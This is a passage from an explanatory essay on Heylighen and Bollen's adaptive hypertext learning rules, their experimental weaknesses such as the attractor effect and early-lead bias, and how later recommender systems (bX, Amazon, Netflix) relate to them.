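Bollen and Rocha (2000) later proposed a way to avoid the circularity. In *An Adaptive Systems Approach to the Implementation and Evaluation of Digital Library Recommendation Systems*, they suggested basing the simulated users' knowledge on data from the research library at Los Alamos. They would identify groups of readers from its download records, then work out which keywords and articles belonged together for each group. Each simulated user would know only part of this structure, as a real reader does.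 The paper describes the method but reports no simulations.

The best evidence that the rules capture human associations is Bollen's smaller study of the 40 most frequent Dutch nouns. Flemish psychology students saw all 40 words on a screen and drew lines between those they considered related. Bollen averaged their drawings, so if 10 out of 30 students connected two words, their link got a weight of 0.33. He then compared the result with a network trained by the learning rules. Unlike the simulation, this study measured people's associations independently of the rules. Heylighen reports that the two networks were "strongly correlated" but doesn't give the coefficient, so we can't tell whether it was higher than the 0.58 between the two English networks.

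None of these studies measured whether people found information faster. Bollen and Heylighen had intended to look at this in 1994. Bollen later mentioned experiments by others in which self-organised networks seemed to have an advantage over designed ones, but he did not consider them conclusive. The 1998 paper treats it as very plausible that people find things more easily in a network that matches their own associations. The volunteers were told to pick the most closely related word, not to find information, and a page closely related to the current one isn't always the page that solves a reader's problem. Web pages can also have misleading titles that disappoint readers after they click, which could not happen with the words in the experiments.

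### The words that few people reached

The experiments revealed a problem with popularity, which Bollen and Heylighen called the "attractor effect". Some words had many incoming links, by accident or because they were related to many other words. People kept arriving at these words, which strengthened the links they had followed, and transitivity then created shortcuts that brought in more people. In the first run, nearly all paths ended in one group of closely connected words. Words outside that group had few visitors and so remained poorly connected.

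Starting each visit at a random word helped only a little. With 600 visits and 150 words, each word was the starting point about four times. A word that users reached no other way would therefore get about four clicks in a month, while the words in the central group together got thousands.

Symmetry reduced the problem in the second run, because every click into the central group also strengthened a link out of it. Bollen and Heylighen found that visits spread more evenly in this run and smaller groups formed elsewhere in the network. But "Cognition" still accounted for about a third of the words in all the clusters. They suggested that the LOB corpus might contain a disproportionate number of texts on intellectual subjects.

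The attractor effect would be harder to counter on the Web, because readers do not start at random pages. The algorithms can't learn which links would be useful on a page that nobody visits.

### Early leads and expert readers

Popularity can also distort the list on a single page if a mediocre link gets ahead early and stays there because it is at the top. Bollen and Heylighen considered this danger but thought it had not occurred, since two runs with different starting weights had produced similar networks. Heylighen added in 1999 that a clearly better link at the bottom of the list would still attract clicks and move up.

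A simple calculation shows how much depends on the word "clearly". Suppose that a page has two links, each click adds one point, and the worse link is five points ahead. If 60% of readers choose the better link even though it is in second place, it is certain to catch up eventually. If its lower position reduces its share to 45%, the worse link gains ground on average. The chance that the better link ever draws level is then

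$$\left(\frac{0.45}{0.55}\right)^5\approx 0.37$$

So in 63% of cases it never catches up, although most readers might have chosen it if the two links had been in the opposite order. The word experiment was a mild test of this. When Bollen and Heylighen put the network back online in 1996, the instructions in Principia Cybernetica's *The Adaptive Hypertext Experiment* asked people to read all ten words before choosing. People reading ordinary web pages get no such instructions, and many will take the first link that looks good enough.

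Many people raised a broader objection with Heylighen, that a system like this would promote the "lowest common denominator" and suppress unusual or controversial ideas. He and Bollen answered that the system never changes the links a page's author put there, so authors can still link to whatever they like. They added that a learned link competes only with other learned links on the same page. People who don't understand physics rarely read pages about quantum mechanics, so the weights on those pages will come mainly from people who understand the subject. As a group, these readers probably know of relevant pages that the author doesn't.

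The 1995 experiments could not test this second answer, as Heylighen acknowledged. Every participant was equally likely to visit any of the 150 words and equally competent to choose a link from it, so there were no specialists. The attractor effect does not refute the answer either, because the people who moved towards "Cognition" had no special interest in the words they were leaving.

The argument is strongest for pages that only specialists read. If a page about diabetes had 950 readers who were patients and 50 who were doctors, its links would mostly reflect what patients find useful. A link that all the doctors follow could rank below one that a tenth of the patients follow. Early choices can also skew the rankings on pages read only by experts. If the first few physicists to visit a page all click on the same adequate link, later physicists will find it at the top.

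Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a much better test of early leads in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a music market they set up online. Their 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

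Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the participants who chose independently, with popular songs becoming more popular and unpopular songs less popular. Success was also harder to predict, because the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the independent participants. By this measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

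They ran one version of the experiment with the songs in a grid in random order, and another with the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, much like the lists in a learning web. Both inequality and unpredictability were greater in the column version. The layout changed along with the order, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. But it suggests that Bollen and Heylighen dismissed the danger too quickly on the basis of two runs. Their clusters could overlap by 76% even if chance had decided the order of many individual links.

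Word associations are probably less vulnerable to early popularity than music is. Most English speakers will agree that "thought" goes with "mind" better than "table" does, whereas tastes in unfamiliar songs vary widely. A learning web also keeps producing new links through transitivity and symmetry, while the music market had the same 48 songs throughout. In one respect the music market should have been safer, because participants could listen to a song before downloading it, but early popularity still affected the outcome. Heylighen later proposed rewarding links according to readers' interest, which would penalise pages that disappoint people but would not help a good page that few of them open.

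In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up from 2008, the experimenters inverted the songs' true popularity ranking. Among 12,207 participants, the false popularity of most songs became real over time, although the reversal did not sustain itself across the market as a whole. The random starting order in the word network could not mislead people for long, because a single bonus outweighed it. But if a website owner clicked a hundred times on the links to a favourite page, those links would gain a lead of a hundred points. Under the 1995 rules that lead would never shrink by itself, and other links could overcome it only by collecting more clicks from lower down the list.

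## How do these algorithms relate to later recommender systems?

Recommender systems were already in use when Heylighen wrote his 1999 paper, and he mentions several. GroupLens, from 1994, used readers' ratings to filter articles in online discussion groups. Amazon listed, for each book, other books that the same people had bought. Alexa, whose software came with the Netscape and Internet Explorer browsers, used an unpublished method to suggest pages related to the one on the screen. Comparing items instead of people also predated the paper. In 1995 Upendra Shardanand and Pattie Maes tested an "artist-artist" algorithm that used listeners' ratings to calculate correlations between musicians, and it did about as well as the usual comparison of listeners.

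A later system that counts which items people choose together may have been developed independently of Heylighen's work. The transitivity and symmetry rules are more distinctive, so a system that uses them, or cites the papers that introduced them, is much more likely to derive from his algorithms.

### From Brussels to Los Alamos

The algorithms have one clear line of descent, through Johan Bollen. Writing with Heylighen, Bollen listed himself as a member of both the Brussels and Los Alamos groups, which worked closely together. At Los Alamos he joined Luis Rocha in the Active Recommendation Project, which built experimental systems for the laboratory's research library.

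In *Biologically Motivated Distributed Designs for Adaptive Knowledge Management* (2001), Rocha and Bollen describe a component called @ApWeb. It uses all three learning rules, with the same relative bonuses as in the second run of the word experiment. They cite Bollen and Heylighen's papers for the earlier work on adaptive hypertext, and Heylighen's 1999 paper for a comparison between their users and insects laying trails.

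The library system collected its data differently from the word experiment, where the lists changed while people were using them. In the library, everyone who opened an article saw the same related documents, the ones it cited, and the program calculated the weights from the server logs afterwards. A link could no longer attract clicks just because earlier clicks had moved it up the list. But readers could not try a new shortcut until the library used the weights to make recommendations.

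Rocha and Bollen report that @ApWeb had produced weights for the 423 pages of the Principia Cybernetica site, the last stage of the 1994 plan, and for about 800 journals in the library. In one example, a spreading-activation search that started from the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* and *Artificial Intelligence* suggested journals including *Statistics and Probability Letters*, *Cellular Immunology* and *Naturwissenschaften*. No keyword search would have found these, since their titles share no words with the first two. Rocha and Bollen call such results very positive, but they did not ask readers whether the suggestions were useful. *Naturwissenschaften* covers all the natural sciences, so it may have appeared only because people in many fields read it. Some of the groupings from the library's logs were also odd. The cluster of journals that Bollen and Rocha labelled "Non-Linear Science"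 included *Preventive Medicine* along with *Chaos* and *SIAM Review*.

In 2002, Bollen and Luce used a simpler method, with no separate rules for transitivity or symmetry. If the same person retrieved two documents in a row within a set time (an hour in their example), the program strengthened the link between the documents.

Bollen and Luce also had a different purpose, which was to show librarians which journals mattered most to their own readers. They analysed 31,992 requests that 1,842 users made in 1998, and ranked 472 journals by the number of links each had in the resulting network. The correlation between this ranking and the journals' impact factors, which measure how often other articles cite them, was only 0.26. They write that their networks express a collective "mental map" and that the method came from adaptive hypertext. They cite Bollen's doctoral thesis from Brussels, but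 nothing by Heylighen.

### The bX recommender

Bollen's next project, with Herbert Van de Sompel, became a commercial product. It relied on link resolvers, library software that takes a reader from a reference in a database to a copy of the article. A reader may use several databases and publishers' sites, each of which records only its own part of the visit. The link resolver handles requests from all of them, so its log can show the reader's whole path.

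The project, called bX, combined logs from several libraries. *The bX project* (Bollen, Beit-Arie and Van de Sompel, 2005) describes a prototype based on 3,507,484 accesses by 167,204 individuals at more than 20 institutions, from November 2004 to August 2005. *An Architecture for the Aggregation and Analysis of Scholarly Usage Data* (Bollen and Van de Sompel, 2006) gives the same totals, but for nine link resolvers at California State University and starting in November 2003. The 2006 account is probably correct, since it names the nine resolvers and gives the times of the first and last records to the minute.

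It also explains that the "individuals" were internet addresses. When many people connect through one proxy server, they look like one reader with very wide interests, so the system links unrelated articles. Bollen and Van de Sompel chose the nine resolvers where this distortion was smallest, and later replaced the addresses with anonymous session numbers.

The data were also sparse, with an average of about 1.6 requests for each of the 2,133,556 documents, so many of the links must have depended on a single reader. The prototype could still give sensible results. For an article on circadian rhythms, eight of its ten suggestions were about biological clocks, including one whose title, "You talking to me?", gives no hint of its subject. The other two suggestions were a *Scientific American* piece called "None so blind" and a review of new progestogens, which are synthetic hormones. Bollen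 and Van de Sompel acknowledge that such examples do not measure how well the system works.

None of the 17 references in the bX paper is to work from Brussels. The paper compares bX's method to Amazon's because it relates documents that the same people have used. For details it refers readers to *Toward alternative metrics of journal impact*, in which Bollen, Van de Sompel and colleagues compare journal rankings based on downloads with rankings based on citations. It also cites Bollen and Luce, which leads back to Bollen's thesis. Heylighen's work is therefore part of the history of bX, but there is no good evidence that it shaped the algorithm. By this stage the transitivity and symmetry rules had gone, leaving co-occurrence, which Amazon was using before Heylighen's paper came out.

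In January 2009, the library software company Ex Libris announced the bX service, which sixteen institutions were testing, and credited Bollen and Van de Sompel with the research (Ex Libris, 2009). *bX Scholarly Recommender Services and More…* (Beit-Arie, 2009) reports that the service was still in a closed test in April, with 17 libraries. Ex Libris' *bX Article Recommender* describes it as a subscription service built into the company's library search systems. The service links two articles if someone uses both in the same session.

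CARLI's *Ex Libris bX Article Recommender for I-Share Institutions* (2021), a guide for academic libraries in Illinois, explains that a library can switch on the recommendations without sharing its own usage data. Sharing is off by default. A library can therefore use bX indefinitely without contributing to it, whereas an ant that follows a trail also adds to it.

### Amazon's item-to-item method

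Amazon published its method in 2003. Linden, Smith and York (2003), in *Amazon.com Recommendations*, explain that comparing each customer with all the others had become too slow for a shop with more than 29 million customers and several million items. Their solution was to calculate a table of similar items in advance:

1. Take an item and find everyone who bought it.
2. Record what else these customers bought.
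3. Calculate how similar the first item is to each of the others.
4. Repeat for every item in the catalogue.

When a customer visits the site, the program looks up a list of similar items for each item the customer has bought or rated, combines the lists, and recommends the most popular or most closely related items. The time this takes depends on how many items the customer has bought or rated, not on the size of the shop.

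Linden, Smith and York mention a common measure of similarity, the cosine. If the only data are whether each person bought an item, it comes to

$$\text{similarity}(x,y)=\frac{\#(x\text{ and }y)}{\sqrt{\#(x)\,\#(y)}}$$

The cosine handles popular items better than Heylighen's formula. In the earlier example, his formula ranked the home page above page x as a suggestion for readers of page y, but the cosine is 30/√(40 × 200) = 0.34 for x and 40/√(40 × 1,000) = 0.20 for the home page. Like lift, though, the cosine has the same value from x to y as from y to x.

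In a 2017 retrospective, Brent Smith and Greg Linden described a correction for the distortion that very active customers cause. For each buyer of product x, Amazon estimates the chance that the person would also have bought y if the two products had nothing to do with each other. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of shared buyers:

$$E(x,y)=\sum_{c}\left[1-(1-p_y)^{n_c}\right]$$

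The sum runs over all customers *c* who bought x, *n*_c is the number of other purchases each of them made, and *p*_y is the share of all purchases that are of y. If that share is 1%, a customer with one other purchase has a 1% chance of having bought y, while a customer with 50 has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If 90 buyers of x made one other purchase and ten made 50, about five of the 100 should have bought y by chance. Finding 20 shared buyers would therefore be a reason to recommend y, but finding five would not.

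Amazon's method and Heylighen's resemble each other because they start from the same kind of data. In describing Amazon's method, Linden, Smith and York cite no work from Brussels. They do cite an Amazon patent, and an international application with the same title, WIPO's *Collaborative recommendations using item-to-item similarity mappings* (2000), dates from 1999, the year of Heylighen's paper. Amazon's method was far more influential. IEEE Computer Society quotes Smith and Linden as saying that the original algorithm had "spread over most of the Web".

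### Missing links and viewing histories

The method most similar to the transitivity rule suggests new links for a website. Ashwin Paranjape, Robert West and colleagues published it in 2016, using Wikipedia's server logs. If many readers of page A reach page C through other pages, a direct link from A to C would probably be useful. For example, if 50 out of 1,000 visits to A lead to C indirectly, the method predicts that about 5% of visitors to A would click on a direct link. Unlike the original transitivity rule, it also counts routes of more than two steps.

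Paranjape and colleagues tested their predictions on links that Wikipedia's editors later added, and found that indirect routes predicted well how often readers would click on the new links. Editors' own judgement was often a poor guide, since two thirds of the about 800,000 links they added to the English Wikipedia in February 2015 received no clicks in March. The method also allows for readers dividing their attention among the links on a page, so ten good suggestions on one page may be worth less than one on each of ten pages.

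Large commercial services have gone beyond counting pairs. In 2025 Netflix engineers described a neural network that learns to predict what a member will do next from the sequence of things they have done on the service, much as a language model learns from text. A table of pairs has one value for the link between two films, whoever is watching, but a model of whole sequences can recommend different films after the same cartoon, depending on whether the person previously watched children's programmes or horror films. It can also use information such as a film's genre to recommend a title that nobody has watched yet, for which a co-occurrence table has no data.

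When Netflix trains its recommender, it gives more weight to watching a two-hour film to the end than to playing a five-minute trailer. This is close to Heylighen's 2001 proposal to reward links according to reading time instead of clicks, although any designer who wanted to distinguish interest from curiosity might have thought of it.

### Who owns the map?

The later systems differ from the learning web mainly in who controls them. Heylighen and Bollen wanted learning to be local, using only information about documents at most two steps away. Each server could then look after its own pages, and nobody would own the whole network of links. Bollen and Heylighen also considered letting readers directly reward good pages and punish bad ones. Customers of Amazon and Netflix also supply the data, but the company decides what to count and can change the formula at any time. Somebody would have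 had to set the bonuses in a learning web too, but the owner of one website could not have changed them for everybody else.

Everyone who opened a page in the learning web would see the same suggestions. bX is similar, since it starts from an article and not from the reader's history. Amazon uses one table of similar items for all customers but makes a different selection from it for each of them. Heylighen's formula for personal recommendations works the same way. But he also wanted the shared links to appear on the pages themselves, where other people could follow them and so strengthen or weaken them. When each person sees a different list, it is harder to notice a bad link that misleads everyone.

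The map has also become harder to inspect. In the word experiment, anyone could keep asking for more words until they had seen all 149 in order of weight. In 2003, Amazon's customers could see why the site had recommended an item and could rate their earlier purchases. This gave them some control over their recommendations, but they could not see the table behind them. A neural network has no such table, and no single number in it represents the link from one film to another, so even its engineers cannot look the link up.

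The systems also have different goals. Heylighen expected his rules to minimise the number of links people must follow to reach the page they want. Linden, Smith and York call recommendations a form of "targeted marketing" and cite how many people click on them and then buy. These goals often coincide, because a customer who finds the right book will probably buy it. They conflict if the shop earns more from a book that is only second best for the customer.

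### Why the Web did not adopt learned links

To work across the Web, the transitivity rule needed browsers and servers to pass on more of each reader's path than HTTP allowed. Bollen and Heylighen were more optimistic about adding the new links to pages, because a system called Hyper-G already stored links separately from documents. But Hyper-G did not replace the ordinary Web, and HTTP never gained the extra line they proposed.

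Privacy is one likely reason. The change would have let every website see where its visitors had just been and where they had been before that. Since about 2020, the major browsers have by default sent a new site only the address of the website a visitor came from, not that of the page. Even the symmetry rule, which needed no change to HTTP in 1996, would now need one to work between sites.

Servers would also have needed a reason to trust each other, because anyone who wanted more visitors could have sent other servers thousands of false reports about readers' paths. A shop would probably not have wanted to display links to its competitors, even if many of its customers went there next. Adding support for the system to a browser would have had no benefit until many servers supported it too.

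Companies that could already see what people were doing had none of these difficulties. Amazon had its own sales records, and Alexa had software in people's browsers. The link resolvers behind bX recorded paths between publishers' sites, which Bollen and Van de Sompel say would be very hard to reconstruct from each site's separate logs. Because each system collected its data in one place, it could learn from its users without changes to the Web's protocols. Collecting the data in one place also made it easier to misuse, and Bollen and Van de Sompel noted in 2006 that search engines had recently faced demands to report what their users were doing.
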